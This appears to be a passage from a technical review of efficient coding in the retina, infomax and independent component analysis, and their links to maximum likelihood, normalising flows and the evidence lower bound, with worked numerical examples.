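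They put these connection strengths into a matrix W and modelled the ganglion cells as X = W(Y + input noise) + output noise, where Y is the signal in the cones. If the cone signals have covariance Q and the two noises have variances s₁ and s₂, the information is

$$I(Y;X)=\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\det\left(WQW^{T}+s_1WW^{T}+s_2\mathbf{1}\right)}{\det\left(s_1WW^{T}+s_2\mathbf{1}\right)}$$

Without input noise, this is Linsker's formula. Doi and colleagues estimated Q from natural photographs, blurred to match the eye's optics. They then found the W that transmits the most information with the same number of ganglion cells, the same total response variance and the same total squared connection strength as the real retina.

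The real connections preserved an average of 59% of the information in the cones, and the best possible ones preserved 75%, so the retina was about 80% efficient. Its redundancy was close to the optimum. Other cells of the same type also carried about 29% of the information in a typical ganglion cell, compared with 26% in the optimal model that most resembled the retina. Among the cones, the figure was 87%. Some redundancy is useful here because it protects the signal against noise, as in Linsker's examples.

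Receptive fields were harder to compare because the theory allows infinitely many optimal solutions. If P is any rotation of the outputs, PW transmits exactly as much information as W and uses the same total resources. Most of these solutions look nothing like a retina. The solution closest to the data had a squared error equal to about 42% of the total squared connection strength, while randomly chosen solutions averaged 194%. Picking the closest solution after seeing the data makes a good match easier to get, so this is only a partial test.

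Rotations leave the matrix WᵀW unchanged. Its entries give the overall strength of each cone's connections to the ganglion cells and the similarity between the connections of any two cones. The theory makes a unique prediction for this matrix, which agreed with measurements from the retina on average, although individual cones varied much more in the retina than in the model.

The 80% figure depends on noise levels that Doi and colleagues had to assume, though changing the signal-to-noise ratios tenfold in either direction made little difference. The model also ignores time and is linear, so it leaves out the thresholds that produced most of the decorrelation in the salamander.

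High efficiency also does not show that any process in the retina maximises information. Doi and colleagues simulated a simple developmental process that avoided long connections, gave cells of each type equal response variance, and balanced the total strength of each cone's connections, and it reached 82% efficiency. If simple local rules can achieve this, an efficiency of 80% is weaker evidence for infomax than it seems.

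### Mosaics and moving eyes

The receptive fields of each type of ganglion cell cover the visual field in a pattern called a mosaic. In the primate retina these fields are irregular, but Gauthier, Field and colleagues (2009), in *Receptive Fields in Primate Retina Are Coordinated to Sample Visual Space*, found that they interlock, so that where one field falls short, its neighbour tends to fill the gap. Rotating the fields by as little as 15 degrees made the coverage less even.

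Researchers have since asked how different mosaics should fit together. ON cells respond to increases in light and OFF cells to decreases, and each kind has its own mosaic. In 2021, one team calculated that, under realistic conditions, a pair of ON and OFF mosaics transmits the most information when the centres in one lie away from the centres in the other. They found this arrangement in rat and primate retinas for ON and OFF cells that respond to similar features. A companion calculation showed that aligned mosaics can become the best arrangement when the noise or the image statistics change.

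Natural scenes also differ between the ground and the sky. *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields* (2023) used efficient coding to predict how receptive fields vary with height in the visual field. Recordings in mice showed the predicted change, including lopsided surrounds near the horizon. *Efficient coding by midget and parasol ganglion cells* (2020) found that two major cell types in the human retina divide natural films into neighbouring frequency bands of equal power.

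Other recent results are less favourable. Eyes jump several times a second, and most earlier experiments left these jumps out. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (2024) included them in stimuli for marmoset and mouse retinas. Some cell types still reduced redundancy. Others, including the parasol cells of the marmoset, fired together when the gaze landed on strong spatial contrast. Even ON and OFF cells became positively correlated, because these cells respond to fine contrast in a nonlinear way that their surrounds don't suppress.

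Ganglion cells in isolated retinas are often silent until the right feature appears. But according to *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* (2023), ganglion cells in awake mice generally have high baseline activity, which is hard to reconcile with a code that saves spikes. The efficient sparse code seen in isolated retinas may therefore be partly a result of removing the retina from the eye.

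### Can the hypothesis be wrong?

The optimum depends on the assumed noise, energy use and signal statistics, so theorists can attribute a poor fit to an error in any of these assumptions. For example, they could propose that correlated cells may need the redundancy to overcome noise, or that cells may fire more than predicted because spikes use less energy than the model assumed. Theorists must also choose which cells should be efficient, which environment they adapted to, and over what period. Critics argue that this much freedom lets efficient coding fit almost any result.

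The criticism has some merit, because one principle can favour opposite arrangements of the ON and OFF mosaics under different noise. *Efficient population coding depends on stimulus convergence and source of noise* (2021) makes a similar point in its title. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* (2024) objects that theories of the optimal retina rely on inaccurate assumptions, such as Gaussian stimuli and noise that is independent between cells.

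Experimenters can measure the constraints separately, before they compare the prediction with the cell. They can count cells, photograph habitats, measure the eye's optics and estimate noise from repeated presentations of one stimulus. With these values fixed, the prediction can fail. The centre-surround theory failed in this way because the surrounds were weaker in bright light than it required. Adding spikes and a limited firing rate to the theory produced a new prediction about the firing threshold, which the recordings largely confirmed, so the change did more than explain away the earlier failure.

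The parasol cells' correlations after a gaze shift are harder to reconcile with efficient coding. They might in principle protect a weak signal from noise, but they are strongest when the image has high contrast, and *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* describes that explanation as unlikely. It seems that experiments can refute a particular model of efficient coding, while the general hypothesis is more like a research programme. It gains support when independently measured constraints lead to correct new predictions, and loses support when each misfit has to be explained by adding another constraint that nobody has measured.

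However, measuring constraints does not show that information is the right goal. Dan and colleagues stressed that efficiency, as they defined it, does not depend on how important a scene is.

### Measuring information from limited recordings

Most of these tests compared response curves or spectra, or used a formula for Gaussian signals, instead of measuring information directly. A direct measurement would need fewer assumptions about the neural code, but small samples make the estimate too high.

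Suppose a neuron fires half the time whatever the stimulus, so its true information about the stimulus is zero. An experimenter shows two stimuli twice each. By chance, the neuron might fire both times for one and never for the other, which would give an estimate of one bit. Smaller chance differences also give positive estimates, and no estimate can be negative, so the errors don't cancel. The estimate averages 0.28 bits over all possible outcomes, and this bias falls to about 0.004 bits with 100 presentations of each stimulus.

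The problem grows quickly with the number of neurons. Twenty neurons that can each be active or silent have more than a million possible patterns, and no experiment lasts long enough to show how often each pattern follows each stimulus. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) notes that, for continuous signals, the number of samples needed by traditional methods grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Many of these methods fail above about ten dimensions.

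A common correction for sampling bias in information estimates is to extrapolate to unlimited data. With enough data, the bias is roughly proportional to one over the sample size. If the full dataset gives 1.2 bits and random halves of it give 1.4 on average, doubling the data removed 0.2 bits of bias and about 0.2 bits remain, so the estimate for unlimited data is 1.0 bit. If estimates from several fractions of the data don't fall on a line when plotted against one over the sample size, the dataset is probably too small for the correction.

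Newer methods train a neural network to distinguish real stimulus-response pairs from shuffled ones. The better the network does this, the more information the responses must carry about the stimuli. These methods can handle images and large recordings, but they have their own errors. Estimates from one popular version, InfoNCE, can't exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a training batch, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. Another, SMILE, tends to overestimate when the information is high.

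Abdelaleem and colleagues show that such networks can be reliable if a few hidden variables account for the dependence between the two signals. In simulations with 500 observed dimensions, as few as 256 samples could be enough. Their procedure stops training before the network overfits, checks whether the estimate drifts as the sample shrinks, and reports a confidence interval. If the drift is too large, it flags the estimate as unreliable. The procedure can't help much when the dependence is spread over many dimensions.

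In *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) estimate mutual information for thousands of neurons by making the stronger assumption that neurons fire independently once the stimulus is fixed. They measure how often each neuron fires for each stimulus, which under this assumption gives a probability for any response pattern. They then simulate 10,000 stimulus-response pairs and average log[p(x|y)/p(x)], where y is the stimulus and x the response. They correct the remaining bias by extrapolating from fractions of the data.

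They applied the method to 8,991 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse looking at 32 striped patterns. About 63 randomly chosen neurons were enough to halve the uncertainty about which pattern was present, and 613 brought the information within 1% of its maximum. The numbers were similar for 32 natural images. In the hippocampus, where some cells signal an animal's location, it took about 174 neurons to halve the uncertainty about which of 32 positions on a track the animal was in. In each case the remaining uncertainty fell roughly exponentially as neurons were added.

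Identifying one of 32 equally likely patterns takes only 5 bits, so the experiment could not have measured more than that. Natural vision involves far more than 32 possibilities, so the result does not show that the other 8,000 or so cortical neurons are redundant. The independence assumption described the cortical responses to stripes well but missed strong correlations among 53 cells in a salamander retina, so the low information that Li and colleagues report for the retina could partly reflect the model.

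## When is maximising output information the same as maximum likelihood?

Efficient coding treats a neuron as a communication channel. Barlow later viewed neural activity as an estimate of the causes of the input, which requires a generative model. The two approaches become the same calculation in noiseless networks that have as many outputs as inputs and an invertible mapping between them.

Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski, at the Salk Institute, arrived at this family through infomax while working on the "cocktail party" problem. Several people talk at once in a room with as many microphones as people, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of their voices. If s lists the voices at one moment and the matrix A holds the weights, the recordings are y = As. The task is to find a matrix W for which u = Wy recovers the voices, without knowing A or s. At best, W can recover the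 voices in an arbitrary order and at arbitrary volumes, since doubling a voice's volume and halving its weights, for example, leaves the recordings unchanged.

### From information to a learning rule

Bell and Sejnowski pass each u through an increasing response curve, x = g(u), and maximise the mutual information I(Y;X) = H(X) − H(X|Y). With equal, vanishing noise on every output, H(X|Y) doesn't depend on W, so the learner only has to maximise the output entropy H(X).

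Take a single unit first, with u = wy + b and a positive weight w. As in histogram equalisation, p(x) = p(y)/(dx/dy). Taking the negative logarithm and averaging gives

$$H(X) = H(Y) + E\left[\log\frac{dx}{dy}\right]$$

The input entropy H(Y) is fixed, so the unit should maximise the average logarithm of its slope. For the logistic curve, x = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the slope dx/dy is wx(1 − x). Differentiating its logarithm gives the learning rule

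$$\Delta w \propto \frac{1}{w} + y(1-2x), \qquad \Delta b \propto 1-2x$$

The term y(1 − 2x) shrinks the weight when outputs cluster near 0 or 1, and the term 1/w increases it when they cluster near the middle. For a Gaussian input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the two terms balance at a weight of about 1.75. The output entropy is then only 0.01 bits below that of a uniform distribution, so the unit closely approximates histogram equalisation.

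With n inputs and n outputs, the Jacobian determinant takes the place of the slope. It is the factor by which the mapping expands or shrinks a small volume, and here it is the determinant of W times the slopes of the n response curves:

$$H(X) = H(Y) + \log|\det W| + E\left[\sum_i \log g'(u_i)\right]$$

The gradient of log|det W| is the inverse transpose of W. For logistic units, the full rule is

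$$\Delta W \propto (W^{T})^{-1} + (1-2x)\,y^{T}$$

If two units develop similar weights, det W approaches zero and the first term becomes large enough to push the weights apart, so different units come to carry different signals. The response curve must be nonlinear, because with linear outputs only the first term would remain and the weights would grow without limit.

Inverting a matrix at every step is slow. In *Independent Component Analysis Using an Extended Infomax Algorithm*, Lee, Girolami and Sejnowski (1999) multiply the gradient by WᵀW, a method Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues had proposed and called the "natural gradient". The update becomes [**1** + (1 − 2x)uᵀ]W, which needs no inverse and converges much faster.

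### Why the rule separates voices

One can split the entropy of several outputs into two parts:

$$H(X) = \sum_i H(X_i) - I(X_1;\dots;X_n)$$

The last term measures the dependence among the outputs. It is the divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their individual distributions, and it is zero only when they are independent.

Jean-Pierre Nadal and Nestor Parga used this split in 1994 to connect infomax with redundancy reduction. If the response curves can adapt as well as the weights, each curve can equalise its own unit's output whatever W is, so every H(X_i) reaches its maximum. The only way left to increase the information is to make the outputs statistically independent. The best code at low noise is therefore factorial, as Barlow had wanted. Linsker's Gaussian case gave only uncorrelated outputs, which is a weaker condition for signals that aren't Gaussian.

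In 1994, Pierre Comon introduced the modern form of independent component analysis (ICA), the search for a linear transform that makes its outputs as independent as possible. Comon showed that if at most one source is Gaussian, the outputs can be independent only when each carries a single source, so independence is enough to recover the sources.

Bell and Sejnowski kept the logistic curve fixed, so Nadal and Parga's argument doesn't fully apply. A unit might gain more entropy by mixing two sources than the layer loses through redundancy. This didn't happen with speech. In one test, Bell and Sejnowski mixed five three-second recordings with random weights between 0.2 and 4, making each mixture unintelligible. After training on about 500,000 randomly chosen time points, about 95% of each output came from one recording, a different one for each output, and the rest was inaudible. The method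 worked for every number of voices they tried, from two to ten. They could not get an earlier network, by Christian Jutten and Jeanny Hérault, to converge on the same data with more than two voices.

These were digital mixtures, though. Real microphones also pick up delays and echoes, which a single matrix of weights can't describe.

### The same objective as a likelihood

Now approach the problem as a statistician would. Assume that n independent sources produced the data, that source i has probability density f_i, and that a matrix W⁻¹ mixed them. The latent variables are the sources u. Because the mixing is invertible, each observation y is compatible with only one value of u, namely Wy. The marginal likelihood therefore needs no integral, only a correction for the change of volume:

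$$\log p(y|W) = \log|\det W| + \sum_i \log f_i(u_i)$$

This has the same form as the expression for output entropy, with the assumed density f_i where the slope g′ was. If the two are equal, then

$$H(X) = H(Y) + E\left[\log p(Y|W)\right]$$

H(Y) doesn't depend on W. The output entropy and the average log-likelihood therefore differ by a constant, and the same W maximises both.

In 1996, Pearlmutter and Parra derived Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm from maximum likelihood in *A Context-Sensitive Generalization of ICA*. David MacKay connected infomax to maximum likelihood the same year, and Jean-François Cardoso published a proof in 1997. Signal-processing researchers had proposed maximum likelihood for separating sources as early as 1990, so infomax was a new way to derive a method that had already been outlined.

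The match requires a response curve that rises from 0 to 1, because only then does its slope integrate to 1, as a probability density must. The outputs of such curves fill at most a unit cube, so the largest possible output entropy is zero. The shortfall has a simple meaning:

$$-H(X) = \mathrm{KL}[\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model}]$$

The 0.01 bits missing from the single unit's output is thus the divergence between a Gaussian and the logistic density that fits it best. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (Makin, 2022) derives the identity for any invertible mapping, with the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant as the model's density.

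Choosing a response curve therefore amounts to choosing a prior for the sources. An infomax network has no explicit hidden causes, but training it has the same effect as fitting a model that has them. The logistic curve corresponds to a density with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. One can also treat x, instead of u, as the latent variable. The prior over x is then flat. Shimazaki uses this approach to recover the infomax gradient from maximum likelihood, and interprets other priors as gain modulation in neurons.

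The likelihood view also makes the method easier to change. The separated signals are u, and the algorithm uses the outputs x only to compute the update. One can therefore derive the update from a plausible density for the sources, without first finding a response curve that seems biologically reasonable.

### When the assumed density is wrong

Cardoso (2022), in *Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry*, splits the misfit between data and model into two parts:

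$$\mathrm{KL}\Big[p(u)\,\Big\|\,\prod_i f_i(u_i)\Big] = I(u_1;\dots;u_n) + \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left[p(u_i)\,\|\,f_i\right]$$

The first part is the dependence among the recovered signals, and the second is the mismatch between each signal's distribution and the density assumed for it. If the learner can also adjust the densities, it can remove the mismatch and minimise dependence alone. With fixed densities, it has to compromise between the two, and the best compromise is sometimes the wrong answer.

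For example, suppose two sources have uniform distributions, and W either separates them completely or rotates them by 45 degrees. The rotation makes the outputs proportional to the sum and difference of the sources. The rotated outputs are dependent, but each has a triangular distribution, which is closer to the logistic density than a uniform one is. The table gives the misfit in bits per observation, with the best output scale in each case. It also covers two sources with a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked and heavy-tailed, like that of speech.

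| Sources | Outputs | Dependence | Mismatch | Total misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Separated | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Uniform | Rotated by 45° | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Laplace | Separated | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Laplace | Rotated by 45° | 0.14 | less than 0.01 | 0.14 |

With the logistic rule, output entropy is higher when Laplace sources are separated than when they are mixed, even though the assumed density isn't quite right. For uniform sources it is higher when they are mixed, so a better optimiser wouldn't separate them. Pearlmutter and Parra report this failure in conventional ICA, which rotated a pair of uniform sources by 45 degrees.

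It may seem surprising that a wrong density ever works. Cardoso's explanation starts from the score function φ = −f′/f, which for the logistic density is 2x − 1. Learning can settle only where the average of φ(u_i)u_j is zero for every pair of different outputs. If the outputs are independent and have zero mean, this average is zero whatever φ is. The correct solution is therefore always a point of balance, but it may be like a ball on top of a hill rather than one at the bottom of a valley. Lee and colleagues use a sufficient condition for stability, which is that the following quantity be positive for every output:

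$$\kappa = E[\varphi'(u)]\,E[u^2] - E[\varphi(u)\,u]$$

With the logistic density, κ is about +0.27 for the Laplace sources in the table, about −0.15 for the uniform ones, and exactly zero for Gaussian sources. So the assumed density doesn't need to match the source density exactly, as long as it differs from a Gaussian in the same direction.

Kurtosis is the usual measure of this direction. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for sharply peaked, heavy-tailed ("super-Gaussian") distributions, and negative for flatter ("sub-Gaussian") ones such as the uniform, whose kurtosis is −1.2.

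Lee and colleagues' extended infomax algorithm uses two score functions, u + tanh(u) for super-Gaussian sources and u − tanh(u) for sub-Gaussian ones. The second corresponds to a density made of two overlapping Gaussians, centred on +1 and −1. As it learns, the algorithm estimates the sign of κ for each output and switches to the score function that makes the separated solution stable. It therefore learns a prior for each source, but very crudely, by choosing between two options.

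In the main test, Lee and colleagues mixed 20 sources: 16 music and speech recordings, three uniform noises and one Gaussian noise. The original rule extracted 14 sources but left the four noises and two pieces of music with low kurtosis mixed. The extended rule separated all 20. It recovered the three uniform noises with the correct kurtosis of −1.2. Under the original rule their kurtosis was about −0.2, as expected if they were still mixed with other signals.

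They also applied extended infomax to electrical recordings from the scalp, which pick up eye blinks and 60 Hz interference from the power supply along with brain activity. A steady sine wave is sub-Gaussian because it spends much of its time near its extremes. From ten seconds of data at 14 electrodes, extended infomax gathered most of the interference into one component, which the original algorithm could not do.

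Pearlmutter and Parra modelled each source with a more flexible density, a weighted sum of several logistic densities, and separated the uniform pair correctly. But Lee and colleagues found that this method could fail on brain recordings, and suspected that 600 time points were too few to estimate the densities reliably.

### Why Gaussian sources can't be separated

If two independent Gaussian sources have equal variance, their joint density depends only on u₁² + u₂², the squared distance from the centre. Rotating the pair therefore gives two new signals that are also Gaussian, independent and equal in variance. Every rotation has the same likelihood. The output entropy H(X) differs from the average log-likelihood by a constant, so it is also the same for every rotation. A better response curve or more data therefore cannot identify the original sources.

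A learner that uses only correlations can work out how to whiten its input, but not which rotation to apply afterwards. This freedom left the shape of the filters undetermined in Linsker's linear network, and it meant that infinitely many retinas were optimal in Doi and colleagues' model.

Cardoso shows where the missing information comes from when sources aren't Gaussian. For linear transforms of a fixed dataset,

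$$I(u_1;\dots;u_n) = C(u) - \sum_i G(u_i) + \text{constant}$$

C measures how correlated the outputs are. G is the divergence of one output's distribution from a Gaussian of the same variance. Making the outputs independent therefore means making them uncorrelated and as far from Gaussian as possible. Mixing tends to make signals more Gaussian, as when two uniform sources gave triangular outputs, so unmixing tends to make them less Gaussian. With purely Gaussian data, G is zero for every W, so W affects only C. A single Gaussian source among non-Gaussian ones can still be separated, because there is no second Gaussian source to rotate it with.

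This impossibility holds for methods that ignore the order of the samples. Pearlmutter and Parra distorted sound recordings so that each had a Gaussian histogram, and then mixed two of them. Conventional ICA failed, with an error of 0.476. The error fell to 0.057 when the model used one past sample to predict each source's next value, and to 0.015 when it used two. The density in the likelihood was then p(u now | u before), which differs between sources even when their histograms are the same. Maximum likelihood leads naturally to this extension, which would have been hard to guess by adjusting a response curve.

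### Edges in natural images

ICA also resolves the choice of rotation for images. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) trained the infomax network on patches of natural scenes. Many of the resulting filters responded to an edge at one position and orientation, much as simple cells in the primary visual cortex do. In a conference version, Bell and Sejnowski (1996) compared these filters with two other sets that remove correlations, one from principal component analysis and one from symmetric whitening, which treats every pixel alike. The ICA filters had the sparsest outputs, meaning that they were usually near zero and occasionally large.

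The logistic curve implies a prior with a sharp peak and heavy tails, like the distribution of a sparse output, so the edge filters are partly a result of that prior. But the prior could not have produced edges from every input, since with Gaussian images every rotation would have been equally good.

A resemblance to simple cells also doesn't show how much the cells would gain from this arrangement. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) point out in *Natural Image Coding in V1* that earlier estimates of the redundancy left in natural images after decorrelation varied widely. Some studies found the remaining dependence insignificant, while others reported that ICA improved on decorrelation by more than 100%. If the true gain is small, redundancy reduction only weakly explains why the cortex has edge detectors, even though it predicts their shape.

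### Normalising flows

Nothing in the identity requires the mapping to be linear before the response curves. A normalising flow is a neural network made of many invertible layers, trained to turn complicated data into outputs with a simple distribution π, usually independent Gaussians. Volume changes multiply from layer to layer, so their logarithms add:

$$\log p(y|w) = \log \pi(x) + \sum_k \log|\det J_k|$$

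Here J_k is the Jacobian matrix of layer k. To generate new data, one draws x from π and runs the layers backwards.

For images, each Jacobian could have millions of rows, and computing its determinant directly would be far too slow. Designers therefore restrict the layers. A common choice, the coupling layer, splits its input into two halves, y₁ and y₂, and changes only the second:

$$x_1 = y_1, \qquad x_2 = y_2\,e^{s(y_1)} + t(y_1)$$

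The functions s and t can be neural networks of any complexity. They needn't be invertible themselves, because the layer leaves y₁ unchanged, so one can recompute s and t from it and solve for y₂. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the values of s. The next layer changes the other half.

Suppose that y₂ is y₁² plus independent noise. If y₁ is symmetric about zero, y₁ and y₂ are uncorrelated but dependent, and a linear transform can't in general make them independent. A coupling layer with s = 0 and t = −y₁² leaves only the noise in its second output, so its outputs are independent.

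Passing each final output through the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian gives values between 0 and 1, whose entropy is again minus the divergence between data and model. Training a flow by maximum likelihood is therefore the same as maximising the entropy of these squashed outputs, which connects it to infomax. Training changes how evenly the data fill the output range. Even an untrained flow preserves everything about its input, because it is invertible.

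Because a flow is more flexible than a linear network, independent outputs no longer identify the sources. If two recovered sources are each reshaped to be Gaussian with unit variance, and the pair is then rotated, the new signals are independent but each is a mixture of both sources. A flow can make this transformation, whereas a linear network can't because it can't reshape the signals first. Even a perfect fit to the data therefore doesn't show that a flow's outputs correspond to real causes.

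### Where the equivalence stops

Each of the network's three conditions matters. If the input is noisy, for example, an infomax learner has to avoid amplifying the noise, as Linsker's did. A likelihood that assumes noiseless mixing has no penalty for amplifying noise, so maximising the two objectives gives different weights.

Unequal numbers of sources and sensors cause a different problem. Pearlmutter and Parra note that when there are more sensors than sources, the square model can at best treat the surplus as extra Gaussian sources. When there are fewer sensors than sources, no linear unmixing exists, and the learner needs a strong prior to decide how to divide each recording among the sources.

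Invertibility makes the likelihood easy to compute. If several values of the latent variables could have produced the same observation, as in noisy models or models with more latent variables than observed ones, the learner has to sum over all of them. The likelihood then no longer equals an output entropy plus a constant.

Even where the equivalence holds exactly, it concerns I(Y;X), the information between the input and the activity it evokes. W is a fixed set of weights with no distribution. The equivalence therefore doesn't establish that maximum likelihood also maximises I(D;W), the information that the learned weights carry about the dataset.

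## Does fitting a latent-variable model maximise information between data and parameters?

The likelihood of a latent-variable model is usually a sum over too many hidden causes to compute, so learners maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. Shimazaki argues that this kind of learning can also be expected to maximise the information between the data and the parameters.

### The evidence lower bound

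For any latent state x, the definition of the posterior gives p(Y|w) = p(Y,x|w)/p(x|Y,w). Taking logarithms, averaging over a recognition model q(x|Y), and adding and subtracting log q gives

$$\log p(Y|w) = E_q\left[\log\frac{p(Y,x|w)}{q(x|Y)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left[q(x|Y)\,\|\,p(x|Y,w)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed the log-likelihood. The two are equal when q is the exact posterior. The learner can calculate or estimate the ELBO without knowing the posterior or the full sum.

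In the earlier lamp example, the sensor reads high half the time even when the lamp is off. If w, the probability that the lamp is on, is 1/2, a high reading has probability 3/4, whose logarithm is −0.415 bits. A recognition model that assigns probability 1/2 to the lamp being on, whatever the reading, has an ELBO of −0.5 bits. The 0.085-bit difference is the recognition model's divergence from the true posterior, which gives the lamp a 2/3 chance of being on.

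The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm raises the ELBO in two alternating steps. The E-step keeps w fixed and moves q towards the posterior. The log-likelihood doesn't depend on q, so the ELBO rises by as much as the divergence falls. The M-step keeps q fixed and chooses the w that maximises the average of log p(Y,x|w) under q, which is the only part of the ELBO that depends on w. If the E-step reaches the exact posterior, the divergence is zero before the M-step and can't fall further, so the M-step raises the log-likelihood by at least as much as the ELBO. If q only approximates the posterior, the M-step still raises the ELBO but may not raise the log-likelihood.

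Suppose eight of ten sensor readings are high, and w starts at 1/2. The E-step assigns a probability of 2/3 that the lamp was on for each high reading, and 0 for each low one. The M-step sets w to the average of these ten probabilities, 0.533. The next two rounds give 0.557 and 0.572, and w converges to 0.6, where the model predicts a high reading 80% of the time.

Variational autoencoders adjust q and the generative model together by gradient ascent instead of alternating between them, but the objective is the same. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) also uses the ELBO as the objective for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps.

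### From likelihood to information

To connect this with infomax, Shimazaki treats learning as a channel whose input is the data and whose output is the parameters. The information it carries is

$$I(Y;W) = H(Y) - H(Y|W) = H(Y) + E_Y E_{W|Y}\log p(Y|W)$$

As long as the learner doesn't act on the world, H(Y) is constant, so only the second term matters. Shimazaki takes p(Y|W) in that term to be the marginal likelihood of the generative model. The learner keeps a single best estimate W\*, which is a function of the data, so the average over W reduces to the value at W\*. The term becomes

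$$E_Y\log p(Y|W^*)$$

The learner can't average over all the data that might have occurred, but the observed data provide an estimate, log p(Y|W\*). Maximum likelihood learning chooses W\* to maximise this estimate, so Shimazaki concludes that one can expect it to maximise I(Y;W). The sequel, *The principles of adaptation in organisms and machines II* (Shimazaki, 2020), describes adaptation, without this qualification, as maximising the information between the structure of the nervous system and the outside world.

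The latent variables enter through the chain rule for mutual information:

$$I(Y;W) = I(Y;X,W) - I(X;Y|W)$$

The first term on the right is what the latent variables and parameters together convey about the data. The second is what the latent variables add for someone who already knows the parameters. The log-likelihood splits in a similar way when q is the exact posterior:

$$\log p(Y|W^*) = E_{X|Y,W^*}\left[\log p(Y|X,W^*)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[p(x|Y,W^*)\,\|\,p(x|W^*)\right]$$

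The first term is the accuracy, which measures how well the inferred causes explain the data. The second is the Bayesian surprise, the divergence between the posterior and the prior. For a high sensor reading with w at 1/2, the accuracy is −0.333 bits and the surprise is 0.082 bits. Subtracting the surprise from the accuracy gives the log-likelihood, −0.415 bits.

Shimazaki averages both terms over the data and identifies the accuracy with −H(Y|X,W) and the surprise with I(X;Y|W). Adding H(Y) to both sides then turns the second split into the first. In this account, raising the accuracy raises the information that X and W jointly carry about Y, and reducing the surprise reduces the information that X adds to W. The parameters gain information about the data until neural activity provides no information about the input beyond what they already contain.

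### Does learning reduce Bayesian surprise?

Learning can increase the surprise, even though the likelihood subtracts it. The surprise rises in the lamp example. The table gives averages over the ten readings, in bits per reading.

| | Before learning, w = 0.5 | After learning, w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.467 | −0.400 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.265 | 0.322 |
| Log-likelihood | −0.732 | −0.722 |

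The two steps of EM change the surprise in opposite directions. The first M-step moves the prior towards the inferred causes, which lowers the surprise slightly, from 0.265 to 0.262. The next E-step recomputes the posteriors under the new prior, which raises the surprise to 0.283. The likelihood improves overall because the accuracy increases by more than the surprise does.

A more general result shows what each term becomes when learning stops. Lücke and Warnken (2022), in *On the Equality of the ELBO to a Sum of Entropies*, study stationary points, where small changes to the parameters no longer change the ELBO. For a large class of models, the ELBO at any such point is

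$$\text{average } H[q(x|Y)] - H[p(x|w)] - \text{average } H[p(y|x,w)]$$

The result requires the prior and the observation model to belong to the exponential family, which includes Gaussian and Bernoulli (yes-or-no) distributions, and the parameters to meet a fairly mild condition. It holds even when the data are finite and the model is wrong. *Generative Models with ELBOs Converging to Entropy Sums* (Warnken, Velychko and colleagues, 2025) proves that the result covers several standard models, including Gaussian mixtures and probabilistic principal component analysis.

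Probabilistic principal component analysis describes the data as Y = WX plus noise of variance σ² in every direction, where the latent variables X are independent and have unit variance. At a stationary point with exact posteriors, the entropies give an average surprise of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(\mathbf{1}+\frac{W^TW}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This has the same form as the information that Linsker maximised, but here it is subtracted from the accuracy to give the log-likelihood. Suppose two-dimensional data have variances of 4 and 1, and the model has one latent variable. At one stationary point, W = 0, all the variation is modelled as noise of variance 2.5, and the surprise is zero. At the best fit, the noise variance is 1 and the surprise is 1 bit. The accuracy is 1.32 bits higher than at W = 0, so the log-likelihood is 0.32 bits higher. A learner that started near W = 0 would therefore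 increase the surprise as it approached the best fit.

So the latent variables need not be uninformative. The three entropies are also those of the model's own distributions, whereas Shimazaki's identification needs the true conditional entropies of the data. Isomura (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Information mechanics*. Bayesian updating makes beliefs consistent with a generative model but doesn't ensure that they match the world.

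### The likelihood is only a lower bound

Shimazaki's derivation uses p(Y|W) for two distributions that need not be the same. In H(Y|W), it is the true distribution of the data that lead the learner to a particular setting of W, but in the likelihood it is the distribution that the generative model assigns to data under that setting.

Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, show what happens when one replaces the true conditional distribution with another. Applied to data and parameters, their result is

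$$I(Y;W) = H(Y) + E\left[\log p_{\text{model}}(Y|W)\right] + E_W\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p_{\text{true}}(y|W)\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}(y|W)\right]$$

The divergence is never negative, so the first two terms are a lower bound on the information. The bound is exact only when the model matches the true conditional distribution.

Barber and Agakov designed codes for noisy channels, where an encoder turns a source into a signal and a decoder guesses the source from the signal. Their algorithm alternates between improving the encoder and improving the decoder. They compare it with EM, but stress that it maximises mutual information, while EM maximises likelihood. In Shimazaki's channel, the encoder is the learning rule that turns data into parameters, and the decoder is the generative model.

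A learner can therefore raise the bound by increasing the information or by reducing the mismatch between the model and the true conditional distribution. The bound can rise even when the information falls, provided that the mismatch shrinks by more.

### One setting for every sample

The difference is largest when one fixed setting of W serves every sample, as it does in a trained model. A constant carries no information about anything, so I(Y;W) is zero. The bound becomes

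$$H(Y) + E_Y\log p(Y|w) = -\mathrm{KL}[\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model}]$$

Maximum likelihood raises this bound towards zero, which it reaches when the model is perfect. If 80% of sensor readings are high, H(Y) is 0.722 bits per reading. Learning raises the average log-likelihood from −0.732 to −0.722 bits, so the bound rises from −0.010 to 0, while the information itself stays at zero throughout learning.

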